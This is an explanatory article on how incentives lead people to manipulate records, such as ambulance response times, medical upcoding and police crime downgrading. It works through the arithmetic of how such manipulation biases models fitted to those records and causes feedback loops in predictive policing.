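# How incentives to manipulate records corrupt training data and the models fitted to it

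## How targets and rewards distort records

Record manipulation occurs when whoever makes a record alters it to gain a reward or avoid a penalty, without changing the thing recorded. An ambulance service that must reach emergencies within eight minutes can put more ambulances on the road, or it can manipulate its records by writing down eight minutes when the crew took nine. The practice long predates computers, but it now also affects the statistical and machine-learning models that organisations fit to their records. These models find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones, so if someone has altered some of the past cases, the patterns include the alterations.

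People who manage by numbers rarely have a direct measure of the *target quantity*, the thing they want to know or improve, such as how ill a group of patients is or how much crime a city suffers. They use a *proxy*, a recorded measure that stands in for the target, such as a billing code or an arrest count. A proxy can differ from its target even when nobody is at fault. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts a case in which researchers searched medical records for signs that a patient would later have a stroke. Several of the strongest predictors, including accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, made no sense as risk factors. The records captured strokes only through a billing code, which reached a patient's file only if the patient had access to care, went to a doctor, got the right tests and had the code added,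 so the model had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care.

Nobody in that story stood to gain from the code, but the *recorder*, the person or organisation that makes the record, often has a *reporting incentive*, which is something to gain or lose by what the record shows. In *Goodhart's Law*, a report on defence analysis, Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues (2022) explain that the problem is so common because direct measures of success are hard to manipulate but also hard to obtain, so analysts settle for measures that are easier to obtain and easier to manipulate.

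### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two maxims from the 1970s describe what tends to follow. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated one of them in a paper he gave in July 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. The paper, which he reprinted in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management*, dealt with Britain's troubled experience of a new system of monetary control. Central banks at the time wanted to hold down inflation, and each looked for a measure of the money supply that had kept a stable relationship with incomes. When they made that measure their target, the relationship broke down. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He later recalled, in an encyclopedia entry reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that he had intended a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited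 observation. He had noticed that the breakdown seemed most extreme for whichever measure a country had chosen to target.

Most people now know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) traces this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following the work of Keith Hoskin. In the original case, the relationship could fail without anyone falsifying a monetary statistic. Financial institutions could devise new types of asset, and the statistics could correctly record the resulting movement of money. The law also covers false records, although they were not its original subject.

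The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979) that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to monitor. Campbell makes separate claims about the indicator and the work it measures. A school under pressure to raise test scores can alter the answer sheets, which makes the scores inaccurate. It can also drop the subjects that nobody tests, which harms the schooling but leaves the scores accurate.

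Neither maxim explains how the collapse comes about. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: the proxy is imperfect, so anyone who selects the highest scorers selects partly for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can measure.
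- *Causal*: the intervention itself breaks the link. Someone who builds enough windmills on a windy site slows the wind there.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with goals different from those of the person using the measure, brings about the collapse.

A recorder who responds to the measure belongs under the adversarial heading. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe "metric manipulation", in which someone sets the measure without affecting the goal, and they classify it under causal effects. Their example is a teacher who changes test scores. A footnote explains that this classification assumes the teacher is the regulator, the party whose goal the measure is supposed to serve. If the teacher is an agent working under somebody else's targets, the case becomes adversarial. Record manipulation is therefore a form of metric manipulation that counts as adversarial because of who does it.

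Where the regulator supplies the motive by offering a reward, Manheim and Garrabrant speak of a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. They write it as a sum:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's measure

The difficulty arises because the reward makes the agent want the measure, in addition to what it already wanted, but not the regulator's goal. The resulting records can still be accurate. The cobras bred for the bounty were real, so a clerk who counted the bodies would have counted correctly. The adversarial class therefore includes much more than false records, and *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes it as "extremely broad compared to the others".

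In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and most of their results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Even then, choosing the top scorers can be useless or harmful if large discrepancies are common enough. A recorder with a stake in the outcome breaks the assumption, because the discrepancy then depends on how far the true value falls short of the rewarded one. If the target is eight minutes, for example, the recorder has a reason to alter a response time of eight and a half minutes but not one of five.

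### Targets in the English health service

The ambulance times are a real case from England. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the "star ratings" that the Department of Health introduced there in 2001. Each public health care organisation received a single published score every year, based on about 50 kinds of target. By the middle of the decade, the system covered some 600 organisations. Managers whose organisations scored badly risked public shaming and losing their jobs, and the organisations themselves supplied much of the data.

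Reported performance improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached only 40 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, against a target of 75 per cent. Once that target counted towards the stars, even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent. By March 2003, England reported virtually no patients waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares were 10, 16 and 22 per cent.

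Part of this improvement came from altered records. Health inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts, the organisations that run the service, had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls falls unevenly past eight minutes, with no break at that point. The "corrected" records had a spike at eight minutes, from which Bevan and Hood infer that someone had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to under eight. Government auditors found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Three had done so for about three years or longer, and in five cases the adjustments came to light only after pressure from outsiders.

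The evidence from emergency departments is harder to interpret. In 2002/03, official figures for 139 of 158 hospital trusts showed 90 per cent of patients getting through within four hours, but only 69 per cent of surveyed patients reported such a wait. Two years later the official figure was 96 per cent and the survey figure 77. Patients don't remember waiting times precisely, so the gap alone proves little. The rise in both figures suggests that patients really were waiting less, but the gap hardly narrowed, which suggests that the official figures still overstated the hospitals' performance.

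Bevan and Hood decline to estimate how much of the improvement was real. Nobody had audited the data systematically. In the scattered inquiries they could draw on, the share of organisations that gamed their targets ranged from 7 to 33 per cent. They argue that when a target is reported as met, a ministry cannot tell whether all is well or whether the organisation has neglected what isn't measured, met the letter of the target but not its purpose, or missed the target and altered the data, which is the only one of these that counts as record manipulation.

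An authority that sets a target may also prefer not to look for manipulation. Bevan and Hood call this a "Nelson's eye" game, after the admiral who put a telescope to his blind eye. Goodhart similarly observes in his encyclopedia entry that authorities often want to show that their targets have been met, and may hold back when they see someone manipulating the outcome. The people expected to check the records can therefore share the incentive to report success.

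Organisations respond differently to targets. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital that twice drew attention to its own failures in heart and lung transplants and suspended the operations itself. Other organisations share the ministry's aims but still game the targets when they have reason and opportunity. Bevan and Hood expect gaming to become more common over time, as honest organisations learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Any large collection of such records therefore combines faithful and altered entries, in proportions that differ between organisations and change from year to year.

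### From the incentive to the decision

Star ratings were for people to read, but an ambulance service could instead use its files to fit a model that predicts whether a vehicle will reach each call within eight minutes. Planners could then station ambulances where the model predicts delay. Each past call supplies *features*, the inputs the model uses to make its prediction (the hour, the district and the distance from the depot). It also supplies a *label*, the recorded answer the model has to predict, here "on time" or "late". The past calls make up the training set, and fitting the model means adjusting it until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

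Suppose ambulances reached a village within eight minutes on 40 of 100 past calls, in eight to nine minutes on 30, and later on the other 30. A dispatcher with an incentive to meet an eight-minute target changes the times of the near misses, so 70 calls are labelled "on time" in the file. A model fitted to that file gives the next caller from the village a 70 per cent chance of a prompt ambulance, when the true chance is 40 per cent. A planner relying on that prediction sends the spare ambulance elsewhere, and villagers who had no part in changing the records go without it.

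Before relying on the model, its builders would normally run a *held-out test*. They set some records aside, fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions with the labels on the records they set aside. If the same dispatcher handled those calls, about 70 in every 100 from the village will again be labelled "on time", and the model will pass. The test checks its predictions against the dispatcher's labels, not against when the ambulances actually arrived.

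People can manipulate features as well as labels. For example, when only life-threatening calls count towards the target, staff have a reason to alter a call's urgency grade, which a model may well use as an input.

In this chain, a recorder manipulates the records before a model is trained on them, whereas economists studying manipulation and machine learning often assume that manipulation comes after training. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) begins with a statistician whose training data are clean. The people the model makes predictions about then manipulate their features, at a known cost, to get a better result. A statistician who knows the cost can work out how much manipulation to expect and adjust the model to cancel it. If a recorder has already manipulated the records before training, the statistician has no clean data to start from. The two situations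 can overlap, since the features people manipulated to get a better result from last year's model may well be in next year's training set.

### What counts as record manipulation

A recorder manipulates a record when a reporting incentive leads them to change it without changing the thing recorded. An entry is manipulated if the recorder would have made a different one given the same facts but no reward or penalty. The recorder need not know that anyone will fit a model to the records. One form of manipulation is upcoding, in which a health care organisation records more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than the patient's condition supports to raise its payment.

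Honest error fails the test because the mistake would have happened anyway. It can also be much more common than deliberate misreporting. Bevan and Hood report that auditors who spot-checked 41 English trusts in 2002 found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three. Honest errors can still be biased in one direction, as when a clock runs slow, but they have no particular tendency to favour the answer that is rewarded.

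Differences in recording conventions can be hard to distinguish from manipulation. The share of emergency calls that English ambulance trusts graded as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, and the trusts did not agree on when the response-time clock started. Two services could record the same call differently without either cheating. But vague rules also make manipulation easier, and Bevan and Hood count exploiting ambiguous definitions as a form of it. A service that had always started its clock when the crew received the message was following a convention, but one that switched to this practice in the month the target was introduced was probably exploiting the ambiguity, even though their entries might look identical.

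With genuine change, the incentive alters what happens, and the records reflect it accurately. For example, a hospital hires more doctors and its waits get shorter. The change can be genuine even when the motive is unattractive. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for just the period when the government was measuring emergency waits. Bevan and Hood rightly call this gaming, but the shorter waits recorded in those weeks were real. A model trained on these records would still be misled if its builders treated those weeks as ordinary ones. Genuine change and misreporting differ in what happened to the patient, but telling them apart from the data alone requires further assumptions.

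In data poisoning, an outsider plants false data to damage a model. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists a closely related tactic, "input spoofing and filtering", among the ways one party can make another's system fail. The dispatcher, by contrast, wants a better rating, and the damage to the model is a by-product. This difference affects where to look for false entries. The dispatcher's corrections cluster just past eight minutes, where the reward is, but a poisoner has good reason to avoid such an obvious place.

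### Hard cases

Bevan and Hood report anecdotal evidence that surgeons decline risky patients when authorities publish death rates. This is believable because one death can change a surgeon's rate substantially. Where about 2 per cent of patients die, a surgeon who performs 100 operations a year expects two deaths, and a third raises the published rate by half. Every record in the surgeon's file is true, but the file omits the patients the surgeon declined. A model fitted to the file has data only on the frail patients whom the surgeon judged fit enough to operate on, and is likely to understate the danger for the rest. Because the surgeon has changed the sample without manipulating any record, an auditor who compared every entry with the patient's notes would find nothing wrong.

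When a teacher drills only the questions on the test, whether the scores are accurate depends on what they are meant to record. They accurately record the answers pupils gave on the day, but they are misleading about pupils' knowledge of the subject, which has not risen with them. Campbell describes an American experiment, in Texarkana, in which private contractors were paid according to pupils' gains in test scores and turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. The contractors replied that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. Campbell noted that most people thought this scandalous, but that whether a teacher may tutor pupils on similar items from other tests was still in dispute.

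It is clearer to take "the thing recorded" literally, as the event that the entry describes. Drilling pupils for a test then counts as a real change in their answers, though it makes the score a worse proxy for learning. When a teacher replaces a pupil's wrong answer with the right one, that is manipulation, and Thomas and Uminsky list several American states where teachers and principals altered pupils' scores. They add that when pupils with inflated scores move on to an honest teacher, their results appear to fall, and that teacher can lose the job.

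Even on the literal reading, it is sometimes unclear whether a record has been manipulated. To meet a rule that emergency patients must reach a hospital bed within 12 hours, some English hospital staff put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Only the name changed, so this is manipulation on any reading. Other hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. These patients spent a short time in the department but waited much longer overall, so whether the record is true depends on whether the four hours were supposed to measure time in the department or the patient's whole wait.

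The last case raises the question of whether a manipulated entry has to be false. Suppose an insurer receives more money for sicker members, searches their old medical charts, and finds that one of them has untreated diabetes. It adds the diagnosis to the record. The entry is correct, but the insurer would not have searched without the payment, and the patient's health has not changed. Under a literal reading of the definition, the insurer has manipulated the record even though it reported nothing false.

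An insurer that earns money from each added diagnosis has a reason to search charts for missing diagnoses, but no matching reason to look for ones it should delete. Some may object to treating this search as manipulation, since it makes the file more complete and an insurer ought to be able to correct an omission without suspicion. But every addition can be true while the file as a whole overstates how sick patients are. The search also affects models that predict the cost of care from diagnoses. A diabetes code mostly marks patients under treatment until an insurer searches the charts, after which it also marks untreated patients, who cost less. A model fitted to files from before such a search will therefore misjudge costs in files from after it, and vice versa. This is a good reason for someone fitting a model to count chart searches as manipulation, even though a fraud investigator, who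 needs a false statement, has good reason not to.

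## What a model learns from manipulated records

Manipulation affects a fitted model differently depending on which part of the data it changes. False feature values distort the weights the model gives those features. False labels change what the model learns to predict, and missing cases change the group of people it describes. Simple arithmetic is enough to derive the main effects and to work out who gains and loses when an organisation acts on the model.

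### Padded features

In this example, a payer gives clinics extra money for every patient with a certain chronic condition. It sets the amount by regression, which finds the feature weights that best predict an outcome. Here the outcome is the yearly cost of care, and the feature is a yes-or-no entry for the condition in the patient's file. Patients without the condition cost *a* dollars on average and patients with it cost *a* + *b*, so *b* is the true effect of the condition. The *misreporting rate*, *m*, is the share of "yes" entries that are false. We assume for now that clinics report every real case, and that the patients they falsely record cost the same on average as others without the condition.

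With a single yes-or-no feature, the fitted weight equals the average cost of patients who have the entry minus the average cost of patients who don't. Of the patients with the entry, a share 1 − *m* cost *a* + *b* and a share *m* cost only *a*. Patients without the entry also cost *a*. So:

average cost with the entry = (1 − m)(a + b) + ma = a + b(1 − m)

fitted weight = a + b(1 − m) − a = b(1 − m)

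Suppose the condition adds $10,000 to a patient's costs, 100 patients have it, and clinics falsely record it for 25 more. Then *m*, the share of entries that are false, is 25/125, or 0.2, and the fitted weight is $8,000. That weight correctly gives the average extra cost of patients with the entry. Accurate records of a milder condition would produce the same weight, so estimating *m* requires information beyond this cost comparison.

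The payer now pays $8,000 on each of 125 entries, or $1,000,000 in total, which is what the 100 real cases cost. If all clinics pad at the same rate, they break even, because the extra entries make up for the low price. A lone clinic that reports only real cases receives $8,000 for a patient who costs $10,000 more, so it loses $2,000 on each one. A clinic whose own misreporting rate is *k* files 1/(1 − *k*) entries per real case and collects *b*(1 − *m*)/(1 − *k*) for that case, which is $12,000 if a third of its entries are false. Money therefore moves from clinics that pad less than average to clinics that pad more, and a payer that looks only at its total spending will find nothing wrong.

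Relaxing the assumptions changes the numbers but not the general result. Clinics would probably choose patients who are at least somewhat ill, since those entries are easier to defend. If the falsely recorded patients cost *d* more than patients without the entry, the weight becomes b(1 − m) + md, which is $8,600 when *d* is $3,000. Unreported real cases also lower the weight, because they raise the average cost of the patients without the entry.

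The weight on the diagnosis also depends on the other features in the file. If the file shows who collects a drug for the condition, and every real patient collects it while no falsely recorded patient does, the regression puts the full $10,000 on the drug and nothing on the diagnosis. If collecting the drug matches real illness less closely, the regression divides the weight between the drug and the diagnosis.

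Some systematic errors do not change the weight a model learns. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) shows this with simulated data in which a score for how specific students' goals are predicts their performance. A systematic error in the score can leave the slope unchanged, whereas random error makes the real relationship harder to detect. Similarly, if every clinic added ten points to every patient's severity score, cost would still rise by the same amount per point, and only the regression's intercept would change. Falsely recording a condition in a yes-or-no field cannot shift every patient's value equally, because the entry stays the same for patients who already have the condition. Every false entry therefore groups a patient without the condition with the real cases.

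### Altered labels

Suppose two police districts, North and South, each have 100 assaults, but officers in North file 40 of theirs as lesser offences. A model that forecasts assaults from past counts will predict 60 for North and 100 for South. A police chief who divides patrols in proportion to the forecast will give North 37.5 per cent of them (60/160), although half of the assaults happen there. More data recorded the same way would not help, because the model already predicts the recorded counts correctly.

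Uniform manipulation can harm some decisions but not others. If South also downgraded 40 assaults, the forecast would be 60 for each and the patrols would split evenly. But a chief using the same forecast to decide how many officers to hire would plan for 120 assaults when there were 200.

Brantingham, in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, tested levels of manipulation well below 40 per cent by removing between 2 and 20 per cent of the crimes from an actual data set, or adding the same percentages, and refitting a forecasting model each time. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in these tests, only substantial downgrading moved the model's parameters by more than one standard deviation, while adding crimes did so at 10 per cent. This is somewhat reassuring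 about light manipulation, but a standard deviation measures statistical uncertainty, and patrols can shift noticeably within it. If North downgraded 20 of its 100 assaults, its share of patrols would fall from 50 to 44.4 per cent.

For yes-or-no labels there is a general formula. Let *p* be the true chance of an event for cases with given features, *h* the chance that a recorder hides a real event, and *v* the chance that a recorder invents one. Then:

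chance that the record shows the event = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)v = v + (1 − h − v)p

When *h* and *v* are the same for all cases and add up to less than 1, a case with a higher true chance also has a higher recorded chance. The model therefore still ranks cases correctly, and anyone who knows *h* and *v* can solve for *p*. When *h* or *v* varies with the features, the model can rank cases wrongly. For example, a district that has 120 assaults and hides 40 per cent of them reports 72, so it ranks below a district that has 100 and reports them all.

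Reporting incentives make such variation likely because the gain from a false entry usually differs from record to record. The ambulance dispatcher, for instance, altered only the near misses.

Random errors can do more damage than systematic ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment with reward models, which learn from people's judgements of answers and then score an AI system's answers. Shifting the ratings systematically barely affected performance on clean test data, while replacing ratings at random did more damage as more were replaced. A model that has to rank things depends on the order of the ratings, which a shift leaves mostly intact and random replacement destroys.

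### Missing cases

A recorder can also leave a case out of the file. This has the same effect on a model of counts as downgrading the case. North's forecast is 60 whether its officers downgrade 40 assaults or never record them.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using survey figures on how often residents of each district are victims of crime and how often they report it to the police. Uneven reporting moved the predicted hotspots away from districts with high crime and low reporting, and towards districts with medium or high crime and more reporting. Semsar and colleagues note that this happened with two different forecasting models, so changing the model would not have fixed it. Nobody in the simulation had anything to gain from the omissions, but a police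 station that turned victims away to improve its figures would leave the same kind of gap.

With a model of risk, the result depends on which cases are missing:

rate in the file = true rate × (chance that a case with the outcome enters the file) ÷ (chance that any case enters it)

When authorities publish death rates, some surgeons decline risky patients. In a hypothetical group of 100 frail patients, half have a weakness that the surgeon can see at the bedside but nobody records. An operation would kill 20 per cent of these 50 and 4 per cent of the others, so the true death rate for frail patients is 12 per cent. If the surgeon operates only on the stronger 50, the records contain two deaths in 50 operations. A model fitted to them predicts a 4 per cent risk for any frail patient, including those the surgeon turned away.

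The damage would be easier to notice if the surgeon had selected patients by a recorded feature, for example by declining everyone over 85. The file would still give correct rates for younger patients. The model would have to extrapolate for patients over 85, but its builders could see that they had no data on anyone that old.

### Clean training data, manipulated inputs

In all these cases the manipulation comes before training. People often confuse this with manipulation that comes only after training, which causes different errors. Suppose the payer fits its regression to honest records and obtains the correct weight of $10,000. The clinics add 25 false entries to the 100 real ones only after this. The payer then spends $1,250,000 on cases that cost $1,000,000.

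| Records used to fit the weight | Records used to pay | Weight | Total payment | Honest clinic, per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | breaks even |
| Honest | Padded | $10,000 | $1,250,000 | breaks even |
| Padded | Padded | $8,000 | $1,000,000 | loses $2,000 |
| Padded | Honest | $8,000 | $800,000 | loses $2,000 |

A payer that refits its model every year overpays by $250,000 in the first year of padding. After refitting, it no longer overpays in total, but honest clinics bear the cost of the padding. If a crackdown then ended the padding, the payer would underpay every clinic until it refitted again.

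For clean training data, Hennessy and Goodhart derive the size of the error in a model that adds up weighted features. Take a feature with weight *w*. Adding an amount *x* to it raises the score by *wx*, and in the simplest version costs the person cx²/2, where *c* measures how hard manipulation is. People keep adding until the next bit costs as much as it brings in, which happens at x = w/c. The score then rises by *w* times *w*/*c*, or w²/c. Over all features:

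bias = (sum of the squared weights) ÷ c

If the weights are 3 and 4 and *c* is 10, people add 0.3 to the first feature and 0.4 to the second, which makes every score 2.5 too high.

The formula matters for penalised regression, a common family of methods that keep the weights small so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in its training sample. Ridge regression caps the sum of the squared weights at *t*, and when the weights reach the cap, the bias is *t*/*c*. The lasso caps the sum of the weights' absolute values. With *c* set to 1, its bias approaches the cap as the cost of manipulation becomes extremely steep.

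Penalised regression is biased even without manipulation, because it trades some bias for less erratic estimates by design. Manipulation adds the further bias that Hennessy and Goodhart derive. A tighter penalty reduces this added bias. In the example, lowering the ridge cap from 25 to 16 cuts it from 2.5 to 1.6. Removing it would require a cap of zero, which would force every weight to zero and make the model ignore every feature. The usual way of choosing the cap does not account for manipulation, because statisticians pick the value that predicts best on unmanipulated data.

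In this version everyone's score rises by the same amount, so people spend money on manipulation without changing their rank. The equal rise depends on the cost function. If the cost depends on the percentage by which someone changes a figure, as may be realistic for company accounts, people with larger true values add more, so the errors are unequal. The ranking would change if some people could manipulate more easily than others, which is surely common among real recorders.

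### Label errors that follow the features

Researchers have long studied wrong labels in training data, known as label noise, often by flipping labels at random. Random errors do surprisingly little harm. Suppose, for simplicity, that a file records 1,000 ambulance calls from villages where the ambulance is either always on time or always late, and that 100 of the labels are false. If the false labels are spread evenly, one label in ten is wrong in each village, and a model that predicts each village's majority label gets every village right. If the same 100 false labels are concentrated in villages with 150 calls between them, the overall error rate is still 10 per cent, but two-thirds of the labels in each of those villages are wrong and the model misclassifies all 150 calls.

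Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues worked out this contrast in theory and tested it in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022). With ten categories and errors spread evenly over the wrong answers, an ideal classifier tolerates error rates of up to 90 per cent, because the true label remains the most common one. If all the errors in each category go to one wrong category, the limit falls to 50 per cent. There is no such safe range for errors that depend on the features. The team trained small neural networks on artificial data and placed the errors on the clearest examples, those furthest from any boundary between categories. Accuracy dropped significantly at error rates of only 10 and 20 per cent.

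That was close to a worst case, chosen for its harm. Mistakes by real people give a fairer idea of ordinary errors, and *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compares them with artificial ones. Paid online workers labelled 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories such as cats and trucks. Between 9 and 40 per cent of the labels were wrong, depending on how the researchers combined the workers' answers. The researchers then made artificial label sets that confused each pair of categories at the same rates, but assigned the errors to photographs at random. Under standard training, networks that learned from the workers' labels scored 4.35 to 9.00 percentage points lower on clean test data than networks that learned from the artificial ones.

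The result does not hold everywhere. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, the gap was only 1.20 points. Some training methods designed for noisy labels nearly closed the gap on CIFAR-10, and one did slightly better on the human errors. In Oyen and colleagues' own tests on photographs, feature-dependent errors did more harm in many settings and less in others.

One likely reason is that people mostly mislabel examples that are ambiguous to begin with. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) found that such errors repeatedly fell on cases a model was already uncertain about, and suggests that this may limit their effect on overall performance.

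In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a model to pick an answer from a list, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Making 20 per cent of the labels wrong at random reduced accuracy by 3.4 points. When the wrong labels all went to the option most easily confused with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. They ran each condition once. The errors depended on the correct answer, not on the details of the message, so the result is evidence about concentrating errors on one wrong option more than about linking errors to features of the message.

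Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, compared two sources of feature-dependent errors: weak classifiers labelling clear photographs, and stronger ones labelling degraded photographs. The source made little difference at error rates of around 10 and 20 per cent, but at about 48 per cent it made a large difference to Co-Teaching, a method that tries to discard wrong labels by keeping the examples a network fits easily. Co-Teaching's accuracy was 65.8 per cent with the weak classifiers' errors, and 42.8 and 44.9 per cent in two comparable settings with degraded photographs. In those two settings, photographs from many categories had been wrongly given the same label. The network could fit this pattern easily, so Co-Teaching kept the wrong labels. The accuracy of standard training fell much less, from 63.3 per cent to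 about 60.

None of these experiments used errors made for a reward. Upcoding probably resembles the degraded photographs in that false entries collect in the categories that pay. The dispatcher's corrections affect borderline cases, as human mistakes do, but they all go in the same direction. If the dispatcher marks every call that took between eight and nine minutes as on time, the labels consistently follow a nine-minute rule, which a good model will learn exactly.

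Im and Grigas (2023) proved in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that when label errors may depend on the features in any way, a classifier's unavoidable extra error grows in proportion to the average rate of label errors. No method can remove this extra error without clean examples or strong assumptions about the label errors, and standard training already achieves the best possible guarantee.

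### When decisions change the next records

A deployed model influences the records its successor will learn from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this using an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two districts. The mix of colours represents the model's current estimate of where crime happens. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

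When both districts have the same crime rate, the mix of balls in the urn drifts to a random value that depends on the balls there at the start, rather than reliably settling at half and half. When a patrol finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in one district and 11 per cent in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second district. This happens even when officers are honest, because the police stop collecting evidence about the district they no longer visit.

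Manipulation can create the small difference that starts this process. Suppose North and South have equal crime, but for every 100 assaults officers in North discover, they file only 60 as assaults. A single round of forecasting gave North 37.5 per cent of patrols. If the forecasts rely on what patrols discover, the urn result implies that North's share keeps falling towards zero.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby, but Ensign and colleagues show that the loop continues. If residents' reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight, and North downgrades both, North's long-run share is about 32 per cent under their formula.

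The speed of such a loop depends on the forecasting method. In a 300-day simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found that predictive policing was less biased and more accurate than the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots, but that its bias grew faster. In some runs, the bias led to too many patrols in White neighbourhoods, contrary to expectations from earlier studies of other cities.

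A model can also supply its own training labels. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) describes a college that trains an admissions model partly on past applicants whom the previous model labelled as qualified or not. In the paper's example, two of the four people in the original training set are qualified. Four applicants then improve their applications to suit the model, which labels all four as qualified, although only three are. Humans label two more people, one as qualified and one as not. The share of "qualified" labels therefore rises from 50 to 70 per cent, and the next model accepts a larger share of applicants. Xie and Zhang prove that under their assumptions the acceptance rate rises every round. If human labels are scarce enough, the college ends up accepting everyone, even though the share of applicants who are truly qualified may be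 falling.

The analysis assumes that applicants' improvements are genuine. If applicants only falsified their files, acceptances could rise in the same way without any initial improvement in qualifications, so the gap would presumably be wider.

Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for cases where using a model changes the data it is later used on. The change can be genuine, as when a bank charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and also distinguishes two goals for a model. A *stable* model fits the data it brings about, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An *optimal* model has the lowest possible error after accounting for how people respond to it.

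The clinic example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the clinics respond to the payment by filing one false entry for every $320 that an entry earns. At the honest weight of $10,000, they file about 31 false entries alongside the 100 real ones, and refitting lowers the weight to about $7,620. At that weight they file only about 24, so the next refit raises it to about $8,080. After a few more rounds the weight settles at $8,000, with 25 false entries.

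This weight is stable from year to year even though one entry in five is false, so an analyst might well take its stability as a sign of sound data. It is also higher than optimal. If the payer keeps the payment for patients without the entry fixed, a weight of about $7,400 minimises the squared error, because a lower weight discourages some of the padding. At that weight, an honest clinic loses about $2,600 on every real case.

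## Models built on police, mortgage and heart surgery records

The distortions described so far were calculated for invented police districts and clinics. Showing that one occurred in a real system requires evidence that the people keeping records gained by altering them, that they altered them, that someone fitted a model to the altered records, and that the alterations changed the model's predictions. Research on policing, mortgage lending and heart surgery provides strong evidence for some of these steps, but rarely for all.

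### Downgraded crimes and crime forecasts

More than a hundred retired New York police officers, all captains or above, told two criminologists that intense pressure to cut crime every year had led some supervisors and precinct commanders to manipulate the figures in CompStat, the department's crime-reporting programme. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) report in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* that some commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. An independent audit commissioned by the department later confirmed the manipulation. This is good evidence that the practice existed, but a survey of retired officers cannot establish what share of crimes the police downgraded or left out, and without that share nobody can calculate how much the manipulation would change a forecast.

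The department had to report serious crimes to the FBI, so commanders wanted those numbers low. But they wanted high numbers of street arrests and summonses, to give the appearance of control, and some officers met their quotas by planting drugs on innocent people or falsifying records. The files for a single neighbourhood could therefore show too few assaults and too many drug offences.

Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, which concealed a 7 per cent rise in violent crime. This came to light only in 2015, after the department had started working with PredPol, which sells crime forecasts. Richardson and colleagues call the misclassification an error, and found nothing to confirm whether PredPol's system used the affected records. A reporting incentive would produce mistakes that make crime look lower, but so could a badly understood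 rule about what counts as a serious assault.

PredPol's precautions would have kept out only some of the manipulated records. The company said that it used only the type, place and time of each crime, and that it left out drug offences and traffic citations because they depend too much on officers' discretion. Leaving out drug offences keeps planted drugs out of the forecast, but it doesn't correct for downgrading, because an officer who files a serious assault as a minor one changes the type of crime, which the forecast uses.

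To find out whether such records could have reached forecasting systems, Richardson and colleagues searched public documents for jurisdictions where the development or use of a predictive policing system overlapped in time with a government investigation, court-monitored settlement or similar finding of corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. They identified 13: Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Ferguson, Miami, Milwaukee, New Orleans, New York, Newark, Philadelphia, Seattle, Maricopa County in Arizona and Suffolk County in New York State. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to train or inform the system. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

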